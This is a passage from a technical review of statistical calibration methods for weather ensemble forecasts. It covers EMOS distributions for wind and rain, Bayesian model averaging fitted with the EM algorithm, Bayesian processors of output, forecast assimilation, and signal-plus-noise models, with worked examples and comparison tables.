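In the example, truncation raises the chance of more than 5 m/s from 6.7% to 7.9%. It also raises the mean from 2 to 2.6 m/s, so μ is no longer the mean of the forecast. The regression formulas for μ and σ² stay the same.

Strong winds are more common than a truncated normal predicts, so researchers have tried distributions with heavier right tails. *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (Baran and Lerch, 2014) used the log-normal, which takes only positive values. *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting on a grid* (2015) used gamma and truncated logistic distributions. The generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution is also a candidate. It describes the maximum of many values, so it suits the highest wind speed of a day.

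In *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, Lerch and Thorarinsdottir (2013) compared three versions of the regression at 228 German stations over a year, predicting each day's maximum wind speed from the 50-member ECMWF ensemble. The third version used the truncated normal when the ensemble median was below 7.5 m/s and the GEV otherwise. They chose this threshold using data from before the test year.

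| One-day forecast | CRPS (m/s) | Coverage of 80% interval | Average width (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.26 | 26.6% | 1.0 |
| Truncated normal | 1.05 | 80.4% | 4.0 |
| GEV | 1.04 | 82.9% | 4.6 |
| Switching | 1.03 | 80.8% | 4.1 |

All three corrections lowered the CRPS by at least 17%, and they differed from each other by only 2%. The choice mattered more for strong winds. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir measured this with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which is still proper but adds up the Brier scores only for thresholds above a chosen value. Above 12 m/s, roughly the windiest 5% of cases, the switching version scored 7% better than the truncated normal.

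The GEV version still allowed negative wind speeds, though their probability exceeded 1% in only about one forecast in a thousand. *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model* (2020) prevents this by cutting the GEV distribution off at zero as well. For wind gusts, *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) found only small differences between truncated logistic, normal and GEV distributions.

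### Distributions for rain

Rainfall can't be negative either, but many days have exactly zero rain, and a truncated distribution gives that outcome no probability. Censoring solves this by moving all the probability below zero onto zero, so one distribution gives both the chance of a dry day and the chances of different amounts.

In *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (2013), the censored distribution is a GEV, restricted to shapes that have a finite mean and a longer tail on the right. Baran and Nemoda (2015), in *Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model*, used a gamma distribution instead. A gamma variable is always positive, so they first shift the distribution to the left by an amount δ and then censor it at zero. If G is the distribution function of the original gamma distribution, the forecast is

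P(no rain) = G(δ)

P(rain ≤ y) = G(y + δ) for y ≥ 0

For example, shifting a gamma distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 6 mm down by 2 mm gives a 1 − e^(−2/6) = 28% chance of a dry day and an e^(−12/6) = 14% chance of more than 10 mm.

Baran and Nemoda make the mean of the gamma distribution a weighted sum of the members plus a constant, as in ordinary EMOS. But they make its variance depend on the ensemble mean instead of the ensemble variance:

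σ² = b₀ + b₁X̄

Wetter forecasts therefore have wider distributions, which matches how rainfall errors behave. Versions that used the ensemble's variance instead did significantly worse, and adding the variance as a second term did not help. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir found something similar for wind: a variable-selection method kept the ensemble mean as a predictor of the GEV's width and dropped the ensemble variance. For quantities whose errors grow with their size, the ensemble mean may already contain much of the information in the spread.

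The benefit of the gamma version depended on the raw ensemble. For 24-hour rainfall in the Pacific Northwest in 2008, it lowered the CRPS by 23%, from 2.93 to 2.25 mm, with an eight-member successor to the earlier Washington ensemble. For ten Hungarian cities over one winter, it lowered the CRPS by only 4%, from 0.485 to 0.465 mm. The Hungarian ensemble was already well calibrated, with 84.2% of observations inside its range compared with an expected 83.3%. The correction slightly worsened the Hungarian Brier scores for rainfall above 5 mm and above 7 mm, although only 394 test observations had any rain. The censored GEV came close to the gamma version in both regions, with a CRPS of 2.28 mm in the Pacific Northwest and 0.477 mm in Hungary.

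### The cost of a single family with one peak

EMOS can move and stretch a distribution, but the forecaster fixes its family in advance. If no member of the family matches the real errors, improving one part of the forecast can make another part worse. Wessel and colleagues measured this for 48-hour wind forecasts at 124 British stations. They trained EMOS on the threshold-weighted CRPS, counting only wind speeds above each station's 90th percentile. Forecasts of strong winds improved by about 1.3% on average, but with a truncated normal distribution the ordinary CRPS worsened by 3.6%.

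Both scores are proper, so this conflict would disappear with enough data and the right family of distributions. Training on a weighted sum of the two scores reduced the loss to 1.6% and kept nearly all of the gain for strong winds. Training for extremes also needed data from many stations, and brought little benefit when the researchers fitted the model to single stations.

*Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) uses a more flexible family, a mixture of a truncated normal and a log-normal distribution. The CRPS of this mixture has no closed form, which makes minimum CRPS estimation very slow, so the paper also tests maximum likelihood. Other extensions keep a single family but obtain the coefficients differently, with a Bayesian model in *Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts* (2015) or with neural networks in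 more recent work.

The normal distribution and most of its replacements also have only one peak. Suppose a cold front will reach a town around noon, and ten members disagree about the timing. Five predict an afternoon temperature of 12 °C and five predict 20 °C. With a = 0 and b, c and d all equal to 1, EMOS gives a normal distribution with mean 16 °C and standard deviation 4.3 °C. This distribution peaks at 16 °C and puts a 36% chance on temperatures between 14 and 18 °C, a range that contains no members. Gneiting and colleagues thought the single peak was unlikely to matter much for a five-member ensemble, which is too small to show two peaks clearly, but noted that larger ensembles sometimes suggest more than one.

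## Mixing corrected members by Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) puts a distribution around each corrected member and takes a weighted average of these distributions, so the forecast can have more than one peak. In the cold-front example, five members predict 12 °C and five predict 20 °C. If every member has a weight of one tenth and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the forecast has peaks at 12 and 20 °C. It gives a 2% chance of a temperature between 14 and 18 °C, compared with 36% from EMOS.

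### From competing models to ensemble members

Statisticians developed BMA to deal with uncertainty about which statistical model to use. An analyst with several candidate models often picks the one that fits best and then forecasts as if it were certainly right, which makes the forecast overconfident. BMA keeps all the candidates. Suppose exactly one of the models M₁, ..., M_K is right, and D is the training data. The law of total probability then gives

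p(y | D) = Σₖ p(y | Mₖ, D) p(Mₖ | D)

The last factor is the posterior probability of model k, which comes from Bayes' theorem:

p(Mₖ | D) = p(D | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(D | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

In 2005 Raftery and colleagues adapted this to weather ensembles by replacing "model k is right" with "member k is the best forecast in the ensemble". For members f₁, ..., f_K, the predictive density is

p(y | f₁, ..., f_K) = Σₖ wₖ gₖ(y | fₖ)

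Here gₖ is the density of the observation if member k is the best, and wₖ is the probability that member k is the best. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For temperature and pressure, gₖ is a normal density with mean aₖ + bₖfₖ and standard deviation σ. Each member has its own aₖ and bₖ, which come from an ordinary regression of the observations on that member's forecasts alone. All members have the same σ.

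Correcting each member by its own regression reduces the ensemble's spread at long lead times, as Hamill (2006) demonstrated in *Comments on "Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System"*. Regression pulls a forecast towards the average of the training observations, and pulls harder when the forecast has little skill, so the corrected members all move towards the same value. Hamill instead corrected the ensemble mean and then added back each member's original difference from the mean.

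### The Packwood forecast

The forecast for Packwood, Washington, on 14 June 2000 shows how the mixture works. Two of the five members predicted about 284 K and the other three about 291 K. In the table, AVN, ETA and NGM are systems at the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction that supplied starting conditions, GEM is the Canadian system, and NOGAPS is the US Navy's. The training error is the corrected member's root-mean-square error over the 25 training days.

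| Member | Raw forecast (K) | Corrected forecast (K) | Training error (K) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVN | 284.5 | 285.2 | 3.11 | 0.38 |
| ETA | 290.6 | 291.2 | 3.17 | 0.27 |
| NGM | 291.7 | 292.4 | 3.22 | 0.03 |
| GEM | 290.0 | 290.8 | 3.36 | 0.24 |
| NOGAPS | 283.9 | 285.5 | 3.49 | 0.08 |

The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the corrected forecasts, 288.4 K. The density has two peaks, near 285 K and 291 K, and the mean lies in the dip between them. The observed temperature, 292.6 K, was above every member even after correction but inside the 90% BMA interval.

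AVN had the largest weight, but its forecast missed by 7.4 K. The weights reflect how the members performed over the training period and don't change with the day's weather.

Some users need a set of values instead of a density. To generate each value, a forecaster picks member k with probability wₖ and draws a temperature from that member's normal distribution. Raftery and colleagues drew 100 values for Packwood this way, and 87 fell inside the 90% interval, which is within the range expected by chance.

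### Two sources of variance

The variance of the mixture has two parts. Write f̃ₖ for the corrected forecast aₖ + bₖfₖ, and μ for the mean of the mixture. If member k is the best, the observation has mean f̃ₖ and variance σ², so its expected square is f̃ₖ² + σ². Averaging over the members and subtracting μ² gives

Var(y) = Σₖ wₖ(f̃ₖ² + σ²) − μ² = Σₖ wₖ(f̃ₖ − μ)² + σ²

The sum on the right is the between-forecast variance, which measures how much the corrected members disagree. The within-forecast variance, σ², is the error variance that would remain if the forecaster knew which member was best. At Packwood the between-forecast variance was 8.5 K². If σ were 2 K, the total variance would be 12.5 K² and the standard deviation 3.5 K.

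The raw Washington ensemble includes only the between-forecast variance. Its spread was therefore somewhat correlated with its errors, but it was too narrow because it omits σ².

The formula also shows a limitation. The EMOS variance is c + dS², with c and d both free. In BMA with equal weights and a common slope b, the variance is

σ² + b²(K − 1)/K × S²

So σ² plays the same role as c, but the fit does not adjust the coefficient of S² to match the observed relationship between spread and error. With five members and a slope of 0.9, the coefficient is always 0.65.

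In *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature*, Jewson (2004) objected that an early version of the method used a single parameter, σ, to set the average width of the forecast, the size of the day-to-day changes in that width and the smoothness of the forecast's shape. If an ensemble's average spread is about right but the daily changes in its spread mean little, σ must be small to keep the average width right and large to damp the daily changes. Jewson also pointed out that the method could not narrow an ensemble that was too wide, and that it used the plain ensemble mean where regression would do better.

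The 2005 version of the method includes the regression for each member, which resolves the complaint about the mean but only partly resolves the one about width, because the slopes are fitted to improve the central forecasts and not the spread. Raftery and colleagues tested this with simulated ensembles for which they knew the correct distribution. When the ensemble's range was a quarter as wide as it should have been, the 66.7% BMA intervals contained 68.4% of observations and averaged 4.8 K wide. When the range was four times too wide, the intervals contained 72.0% and averaged 8.2 K, although the weather was equally predictable in both cases.

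When applied to a simulated ensemble that was already calibrated, BMA produced slightly overdispersed forecasts. The 66.7% intervals contained 71.7% of observations, and the 90% intervals contained 91.7%. BMA always adds σ² to the variance among the members, and shrinking the members with slopes of about 0.90 offset only part of this increase. In another simulation, where the forecasts were unrelated to the observations, the slopes fell almost to zero and BMA issued climatology, the best possible forecast in that situation.

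### Fitting the weights with the EM algorithm

Raftery and colleagues chose the weights and σ by maximum likelihood, which means maximizing

Σ log [Σₖ wₖ gₖ(y | fₖ)]

where the outer sum runs over all n past cases, each a station and a day. This treats forecast errors as independent, which is unrealistic for neighbouring stations, though Raftery and colleagues expected the estimates to be insensitive to it.

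The maximum has no formula. But if the forecaster knew which member had been best in each past case, the fitting would be easy: wₖ would be the share of cases in which member k was best, and σ² the mean squared error of the best members. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm replaces this missing knowledge with probabilities:

1. Regress the observations on each member to obtain aₖ and bₖ.
2. Choose starting values for the weights and σ, such as equal weights.
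3. For each past case, compute the probability that member k was the best: zₖ = wₖgₖ(y | fₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ(y | fⱼ).
4. Set each weight to the average of its zₖ over the n cases, and set σ² to the average over cases of Σₖ zₖ(y − f̃ₖ)².
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values stop changing.

Step 3 is the expectation step, and step 4 is the maximization step. Raftery and colleagues then made a final adjustment to σ to minimize the CRPS on the training data.

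Step 3 applies Bayes' theorem to one past case, with the current weights as the prior. For the Packwood forecast, with σ = 2 K and a later observation of 292.6 K, the probability of having been the best member is 53% for ETA, 40% for GEM, 7% for NGM, and about 0.1% for AVN and NOGAPS together. NGM was the closest, only 0.2 K from the observation, but ETA and GEM were also close and had much larger prior weights.

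No repetition of steps 3 and 4 lowers the likelihood. As with EMOS, the result may still depend on the starting values.

### Why a good member can have almost no weight

NGM had the third-smallest training error of the five members, but its weight was only 0.03 because its forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with ETA's and 0.95 with AVN's. If two members were identical, any split of their combined weight would fit equally well. If they are nearly identical but one is slightly better, moving weight to the better one raises the likelihood, and the other can end up with almost none.

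GEM was less accurate than NGM but had a weight of 0.24. Its correlations with the other members were only 0.89 to 0.91, so it was more often close to the observation when the others were not.

A small weight, like a zero weight in EMOS⁺, suggests that a member is redundant, not that its forecasts are bad. When Raftery and colleagues removed NGM, the coverage and average width of the 90% intervals did not change, and the CRPS remained 1.62 K. The University of Washington dropped the member from its ensemble in August 2000. Raftery and colleagues advised looking at more variables, lead times and months before dropping a member, since one that is redundant for temperature may be useful for something else.

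Nearly identical ensemble members caused negative weights in EMOS. BMA weights are easier to interpret because they cannot be negative, but the data determine how weight is split between similar members just as poorly.

### Results for the Washington ensemble

In the Washington test, the 66.7% BMA intervals contained 66.9% of the observed temperatures, and the 90% intervals contained 90.0%. However, Raftery and colleagues had tuned the training window on the same days.

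The 90% BMA intervals for temperature averaged 9.6 K wide, compared with 28.3 K for climatology. This comparison overstates the benefit of BMA because the climatological forecast pooled temperatures from every station between January and June into one distribution, which included differences between mountains and coast and between winter and summer. Climatology is a fairer baseline for pressure, which depends less on terrain and season. The 90% BMA intervals for pressure contained 90.4% of observations and averaged 8.3 millibars wide, compared with 21.8 millibars for climatology.

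The mean of the BMA temperature forecast had a root-mean-square error of 2.94 K, compared with 3.18 K for the raw ensemble mean and 3.01 K for the best corrected member. In the EMOS study, the unweighted average of the corrected members had an error of 2.95 K, so most of the improvement over the raw mean came from removing bias and little came from the weights.

### Rain, wind and irregular ensembles

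BMA can handle other weather variables if gₖ has a suitable form. For rain, Sloughter and others (2007) gave each member's distribution two parts. The first is the probability of zero rain, from a logistic regression on the member's forecast. The second is a gamma distribution for the cube root of the amount if it does rain. Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting (2010), in *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members Using Bayesian Model Averaging*, applied this version to two-day forecasts of daily rainfall in the Pacific Northwest. It lowered the CRPS for 2007 from 1.75 to 1.35 mm.

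*Probabilistic Wind Speed Forecasting Using Ensembles and Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sloughter, Gneiting and Raftery, 2010) uses a gamma distribution for each member, with a mean and standard deviation that both increase linearly with the member's forecast. With the paper's average coefficients for 2003, a forecast of 10 knots gives a distribution with mean 10.1 and standard deviation 3.9 knots, and a forecast of 20 knots gives one with mean 17.3 and standard deviation 6.4 knots.

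They tested the method on two-day forecasts of maximum wind speed from an eight-member ensemble. The raw ensemble's range contained 33.3% of observations, compared with the 77.8% expected of a calibrated ensemble. The simplest version of BMA, which used the same regression coefficients for all members, gave intervals that contained 77.7%, and it lowered the CRPS from 2.92 to 2.40 knots. The weather stations had rounded wind speeds to whole knots and recorded anything below one knot as zero. Sloughter and colleagues tried several ways of allowing for the rounding, but the forecasts hardly changed.

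Exchangeable members need equal weights and equal regression coefficients. If group i has mᵢ exchangeable members, each with weight wᵢ, the weights must satisfy

Σᵢ mᵢwᵢ = 1

The EM algorithm changes only in step 4, which now averages zₖ over the members of a group as well as over the past cases. Fraley and colleagues used this for an 88-member ensemble with eight distinct members and 80 exchangeable ones, which reduced the number of different weights from 88 to nine. When they ignored exchangeability and fitted all 88 weights separately, the weights of the 80 exchangeable members fluctuated at random, but their sum stayed nearly the same. The CRPS was 1.48 °C either way.

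Members can also be missing, for example because a computer or data link failed. In the eight-member Washington ensemble, at least one member was missing from 16% of the temperature cases in 2006. The simplest remedy is to drop the missing member and rescale the other weights so they add to 1. If AVN had been missing at Packwood, dividing the other weights by their sum, 0.62, would have given 0.44 for ETA, 0.39 for GEM, 0.13 for NOGAPS and 0.05 for NGM. Fraley and colleagues compared rescaling with several alternatives, including estimating the missing forecast from the available members. They recommended rescaling because the scores for temperature and rain differed by about 1% at most.

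### How Bayesian the method is

The original statistical form of BMA assumes that one model is right for the whole dataset, so a model with a small advantage in each case ends up with nearly all the probability. The weather version allows the best member to change from one case to the next, so its weights are less extreme. At Packwood, for example, the training errors of AVN and GEM were 3.11 K and 3.36 K. With normal errors, 100 independent cases and equal prior probabilities, the original method would favour AVN by (3.36/3.11)¹⁰⁰, or about 2,300 to 1. The weather version gave AVN a weight of 0.38 and GEM a weight of 0.24.

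Statisticians call such a model a finite mixture. Its weights estimate how often each member is best, and more data make these estimates more precise without pushing one weight towards 1. Sloughter and colleagues acknowledge that the method departs from traditional BMA and that one can regard it as a mixture model.

The fitting is not Bayesian in the usual sense either. The weights are maximum-likelihood estimates, although Raftery and colleagues describe them as posterior probabilities. The method puts no prior on the weights or on σ, and it produces a plug-in forecast. It uses Bayes' theorem only in step 3, to calculate the probability that a member was the best in a past case.

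The idea of a best member is also open to question. Critics of the original method say it is unrealistic to assume that the true model is among the candidates. Link and Barker (2006), writing for ecologists, defend the method and argue that anyone who uses model weights for prediction must interpret them as posterior model probabilities. In a weather ensemble, nobody believes that any member is exactly right, and σ allows the best one to be wrong by several degrees. When members are exchangeable, being the best has no lasting meaning, because member 7 today has no particular connection to member 7 tomorrow. The mixture is still a valid probability distribution, and forecasters can check its calibration without believing in a best member. Assuming a best member is more harmful when people treat the weights as a ranking of the models, as the NGM example shows.

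Roulston and Smith's 2003 method relies more heavily on the premise. It identifies the best member in each past case, collects the errors of those members, and puts the resulting error distribution around every member of a new ensemble. Raftery and colleagues object that the best member is usually uncertain, and that using many weather variables to identify it assumes that the same member is best for all of them. The EM algorithm avoids choosing a single best member by dividing each past case among the members.

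### Unstable weights and overfitting

The most serious practical criticism concerns the weights of large ensembles. *Calibrated surface temperature forecasts from the Canadian ensemble prediction system* fitted 16 weights separately at each station. Only one of the 40 training cases changed each day, yet the weights at Montreal often changed greatly overnight. Some members had almost no weight at certain lead times, and occasionally a single member had nearly all the weight.

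Hamill suspected that the weights were overfitted to chance features of the training data. To test this, he used an ensemble of 14 exchangeable members from a set of reforecasts, whose weights should all have been equal. He forecast the temperature about 1.5 km above the ground near Montreal, four days ahead, for 8,355 days, and measured skill by the CRPS relative to climatology.

| Training data | Equal weights | Weights from the EM algorithm |
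|---|---|---|
| Previous 40 days | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 22 other years, 91 days from each | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Fitting the weights to 40 days of training data made the forecasts worse than keeping the weights equal. As the algorithm ran longer, the weights became more unequal and fitted the training data better but new data worse. With 22 years of training data, the weights stayed nearly equal and this overfitting disappeared.

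Fraley and colleagues also fitted separate weights to exchangeable members, but their forecasts did not suffer, probably because they had more training data. Hamill trained on 40 cases from one location, while they pooled 30 days of data from several hundred stations, or roughly 14,000 cases. Those cases were not independent, but they still contained far more information than Hamill's 40.

Hamill proposed a simpler rule for short training periods, which makes each weight inversely proportional to the member's mean squared error sₖ²:

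wₖ = (1/sₖ²) / Σⱼ (1/sⱼ²)

For the Packwood members, this rule gives weights of 0.22, 0.21, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.17 in the order of the table, close to equal weighting. It ignores correlations, so NGM gets as much weight as ETA. Hamill argues that this does little harm, because moving weight between two nearly identical forecasts hardly changes the result. Ignoring correlations could matter more if an ensemble contained many near-copies of one member, since together they would outweigh an independent member that was just as accurate.

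Another response is to estimate the uncertainty of the weights. Vrugt, Diks and Clark did this in 2008 with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that draw many sets of parameters from the posterior distribution. Averaging the forecasts from all the draws gives a posterior predictive distribution. According to Fraley and colleagues, this took much more computing than the EM algorithm and gave similar forecasts. Sloughter and colleagues add that the posterior distributions of the parameters were narrow, as they would expect with so much data.

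Parameter uncertainty may still matter in other settings, even though the forecasts in that experiment were similar. A fully Bayesian fit should help most when a forecaster has only a few dozen cases, as in Hamill's experiment, and the choice of prior also matters more there. A prior that favours equal weights would pull the estimated weights closer together. Di Narzo and Cocchi took the Bayesian approach further in 2010 with a hierarchical model for ensembles whose members are exchangeable. In hydrology, *Improving Bayesian Model Averaging for Ensemble Flood Modeling* argues for MCMC on the grounds that applications of BMA have paid too little attention to uncertainty in the weights.

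### BMA compared with EMOS

The two 2005 papers on the Washington ensemble allow a rough comparison of BMA and EMOS. They appear to use the same 39 test days, since both report the same coverage for the raw ensemble. For temperature, BMA had a CRPS of 1.62 K and EMOS 1.61 K, and their logarithmic scores were 2.55 and 2.49. For pressure, the root-mean-square error of the central forecast was 2.59 millibars for BMA and 2.48 for EMOS. EMOS was slightly better on all three measures, but it was trained on 40 days and BMA on 25, so the difference may not be due to the method.

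*Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods* (Baran, Horányi and Nemoda, 2013) tested both methods under the same conditions, using 42-hour forecasts from an 11-member ensemble for ten Hungarian cities and training windows of 35 days for temperature and 43 days for wind. The range of a calibrated ensemble of this size would contain 83.3% of observations. The table shows results for the versions that treat the ten perturbed members as exchangeable, with temperatures in kelvin and wind speeds in metres per second. The mean absolute error is that of the forecast median.

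| Variable | Forecast | CRPS | Mean absolute error | Coverage of 83.3% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Raw ensemble | 1.228 | 1.567 | 60.5% | 3.98 |
| Temperature | BMA | 1.082 | 1.510 | 83.0% | 5.14 |
| Temperature | EMOS | 1.069 | 1.477 | 87.6% | 5.77 |
| Wind speed | Raw ensemble | 0.803 | 1.069 | 68.2% | 2.88 |
| Wind speed | BMA, gamma | 0.760 | 1.075 | 81.9% | 3.72 |
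| Wind speed | BMA, truncated normal | 0.698 | 1.045 | 85.5% | 3.76 |
| Wind speed | EMOS, truncated normal | 0.741 | 1.038 | 88.1% | 3.98 |

For temperature, EMOS had a 1% lower CRPS than BMA because its central forecasts were more accurate. However, its intervals were too wide, while BMA's coverage was almost exactly right. Baran and colleagues preferred BMA for its calibration and sharpness, although the CRPS reflects both.

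For wind, BMA with truncated normal distributions had a 6% lower CRPS than EMOS. This gain is surprisingly large, since BMA's central forecasts were no better and its intervals were only 5% narrower, so it needs confirmation from other data. The gamma version of BMA had a higher CRPS than EMOS, and its median forecasts were slightly worse than those of the raw ensemble. Baran and colleagues suspected that the cause was its bias correction, which used the same coefficients for every member. The choice of distribution and bias correction therefore mattered more than the choice between BMA and EMOS.

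The best bias correction can also change over time. In *Probabilistic temperature forecasting with statistical calibration in Hungary*, which covers the winter of 2010–11, BMA scored best with no bias correction. Correcting by regression did best in the later comparison, after changes to the ensemble had improved its spread but introduced a slight bias.

EMOS usually has fewer parameters and is faster to fit, but BMA can represent two competing outcomes with a two-peaked density. Most of the BMA densities for the Washington ensemble had only one peak, so two-peaked forecasts may be too rare to affect average scores much.

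## Using Bayes' theorem on forecasts and observations together

BMA uses Bayes' theorem only to work out which member was probably the best. Another family of methods applies the theorem to the weather itself. Before any forecast arrives, a reasonable distribution for tomorrow's temperature y is climatology, so climatology becomes the prior. The forecast x is then evidence about y. Its likelihood, p(x | y), comes from the archive and describes which forecasts the model issued when the temperature turned out to be y. The posterior is the corrected forecast:

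p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

EMOS and other regressions estimate p(y | x) directly. The Bayesian route estimates how forecasts depend on the weather and then reverses the relationship.

With normal distributions the calculation is short. Let the prior have mean m and variance τ², and let past forecasts follow x = a + by + error, where the error has variance v. Multiplying the two densities gives another normal density in y, with

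variance = 1/(1/τ² + b²/v)

mean = variance × [m/τ² + b(x − a)/v]

Suppose temperatures on this date have mean 10 °C and variance 16, and the forecast is 16 °C. Suppose also that the forecasts are unbiased, so a = 0 and b = 1, with an error variance of 4. The posterior variance is 1/(1/16 + 1/4) = 3.2, and the posterior mean is 3.2 × (10/16 + 16/4) = 14.8 °C.

The correction lowers the forecast by 1.2 °C even though the forecasts are unbiased. In this climate, days near 14 °C are more common than days near 18 °C, so a forecast of 16 °C is more often an overestimate than an underestimate. The chance of exceeding 16 °C is therefore 25%, not 50%.

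If the forecasts don't depend on the weather at all, b = 0 and the forecast drops out of both formulas, leaving the climatological mean of 10 °C and variance of 16. A poor but unbiased forecast has an intermediate effect. With an error variance of 64, the same forecast of 16 °C gives a mean of 11.2 °C and a variance of 12.8.

### Krzysztofowicz's Bayesian processors

The main practical argument for this approach is that observations usually go back further than forecasts from the current model. Krzysztofowicz, in *Bayesian Processor of Output*, gives the example of forecasting August rain at one station, where ten years of observations supply 310 days of data but four years of model output supply only 124 pairs of forecasts and observations. Ordinary model output statistics uses only the 124 pairs, while a Bayesian processor uses them for the likelihood and all 310 days for the prior.

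For a yes-or-no event, the calculation multiplies odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × p(x | event)/p(x | no event)

If it rains on 30% of days and today's model output is three times as common before wet days as before dry ones, the odds of rain rise from 0.43 to 1.29, a probability of 56%. At a station where it rains on 10% of days, the same output gives a 25% probability.

Rainfall and wind speed are not normally distributed, so Krzysztofowicz replaces each value with the standard normal value at the same percentile. For example, an amount at the 90th percentile of the local climate becomes 1.28. The method then fits a linear relationship between the transformed forecasts and observations, applies the formulas for normal distributions and transforms the result back. Each variable can have any distribution, but the method assumes that the relationship is linear after the transformations.

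Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2006), in *Bayesian Processor of Output for Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting*, compared the processor with the US National Weather Service's model output statistics. The preliminary results for Buffalo, New York, cover rainfall amounts on 98 wet occasions in two cool seasons. The calibration score measures the gap between stated and observed frequencies at the forecast quartiles, where 0 is the best score and 0.54 the worst. At three lead times, the processor scored 0.04, 0.02 and 0.08, while model output statistics scored 0.16, 0.16 and 0.14. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.05 by chance on 98 independent cases, so the processor's scores are consistent with good calibration.

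The processor was also much simpler. In an example for Quillayute, Washington, it used three predictors and 15 parameters, while the operational method used 15 predictors and 80 parameters. But some of the improvement could come from local fitting rather than Bayes' theorem, because the processor was calibrated for each station and the operational equations for whole regions.

The same idea extends to ensembles. In *Bayesian Processor of Ensemble*, Krzysztofowicz (2010) combines the information in all members with the climatic record, then maps each raw member to a corrected one. *Combining the Bayesian processor of output with Bayesian model averaging* joins the two approaches in a hierarchical model that improved temperature forecasts at eight stations in Quebec.

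### Forecast assimilation

Stephenson, Coelho and colleagues (2005), in *Forecast assimilation*, extended the method to whole maps and several models. The name mirrors data assimilation, which uses observations to update the model's state. Forecast assimilation instead uses model output to update an estimate of future observations.

Let y be a list of future observations with prior mean y_b and covariance matrix C. Let the model forecasts x, given y, have mean G(y − y₀) and covariance S, where G describes how forecasts respond to the weather and y₀ allows for bias. The corrected forecast is

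y_b + L[x − G(y_b − y₀)], with L = CGᵀ(GCGᵀ + S)⁻¹

In the temperature example, C = 16, S = 4, G = 1 and y₀ = 0, so L = 0.8 and the result is 10 + 0.8 × (16 − 10) = 14.8 °C, as before.

With these normal models and plug-in estimates, the Bayesian method gives a different forecast from regression only if the prior contains information from outside the training data. For a single forecast and observation, GC is their covariance and G²C + S is the variance of the forecast. If C, G and S all come from the same training data, L is the covariance divided by the forecast variance, which is the ordinary regression slope. Stephenson and colleagues prove the same result for any number of variables.

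They tested it on six-month forecasts of sea surface temperature at 56 points along the equatorial Pacific. Seven climate models supplied nine-member ensembles for 1980–2001. There were 392 forecast values per occasion but only 21 cases for fitting, so they first reduced the maps to three large-scale patterns.

| Forecast | Root-mean-square error (°C) | Brier score for below-normal temperatures |
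|---|---|---|
| Individual models | 0.82 to 1.46 | 0.20 to 0.29 |
| Average of the seven models | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Forecast assimilation, prior from 1980–2001 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Forecast assimilation, prior from 1958–2001 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Climatology | 1.13 | 0.25 |

The improvement over the average of the models was largest in the western Pacific, where the models often predicted the wrong sign for the anomaly. Using the extra 22 years of observations for the prior did not change the scores, so regression alone could have produced the whole improvement. The scores may also be slightly too high, because the method used three patterns, the choice that scored best.

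### The Bayesian joint probability model for streamflow

Wang, Robertson and Chiew introduced the Bayesian joint probability model in 2009 for seasonal forecasts of Australian rivers. The model applies a power transformation to each variable, then describes the predictors and future flows with a single multivariate normal distribution. The predictors can include recent flow and indices of El Niño. The forecast is the distribution of future flows conditional on the current values of the predictors, averaged over parameter values sampled with MCMC.

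Suppose the logarithm of seasonal flow has a standard deviation of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6 with the predictor, and the median flow is 100 units. Climatology gives an 80% interval from 36 to 279 units. If the predictor is one standard deviation above normal, the median rises to 100 × e^(0.6 × 0.8) = 162 units. The standard deviation of the logarithm falls to 0.8 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.64, and the 80% interval runs from 71 to 367 units.

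The first application covered three gauges in the Murrumbidgee catchment in south-east Australia, where the model's forecasts were good and the fitted distribution was consistent with the observed data. Because the model describes all the variables together, it can forecast several sites jointly and use years with some records missing. In 2011 Wang and Robertson extended it to rivers that sometimes stop flowing by treating zero flow as a censored value, as in the earlier rainfall models.

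### The signal-plus-noise model

The methods so far treat a forecast as one number or a list of numbers. Siegert, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts*, model the members of an ensemble individually. For year t and member r,

yₜ = μy + sₜ + εₜ

xₜᵣ = μx + βsₜ + ηₜᵣ

The signal sₜ is the predictable part of the weather, which the observation and all the members share. εₜ is the noise in the observation, and ηₜᵣ is the noise in each member. All three are independent normal variables with mean zero and variances σs², σε² and ση². The members are exchangeable with each other, but they are exchangeable with the observation only if μx = μy, β = 1 and ση² = σε². If β is below 1, the ensemble contains a weakened version of the signal.

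The corrected forecast follows from the variances and the covariance. Averaging R members leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by R, so the ensemble mean x̄ has

variance of x̄ = β²σs² + ση²/R

covariance of x̄ and y = βσs²

The observation has variance σs² + σε². For two jointly normal variables, the mean of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the known variable. The variance that remains is the original variance minus the squared covariance divided by that same quantity. This gives

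slope = βσs²/(β²σs² + ση²/R)

mean = μy + slope × (x̄ − μx)

variance = σε² + σs² × ση²/(Rβ²σs² + ση²)

The last formula adds the observation's own noise to the uncertainty about the signal that remains after seeing R members.

For example, let σs² = 1, σε² = 3, β = 0.5 and ση² = 4, with 20 members. The variance of the ensemble mean is 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, and the slope is 0.5/0.45 = 1.11. The predictive variance is 3 + 4/(5 + 4) = 3.44, only 14% less than the climatological variance of 4.

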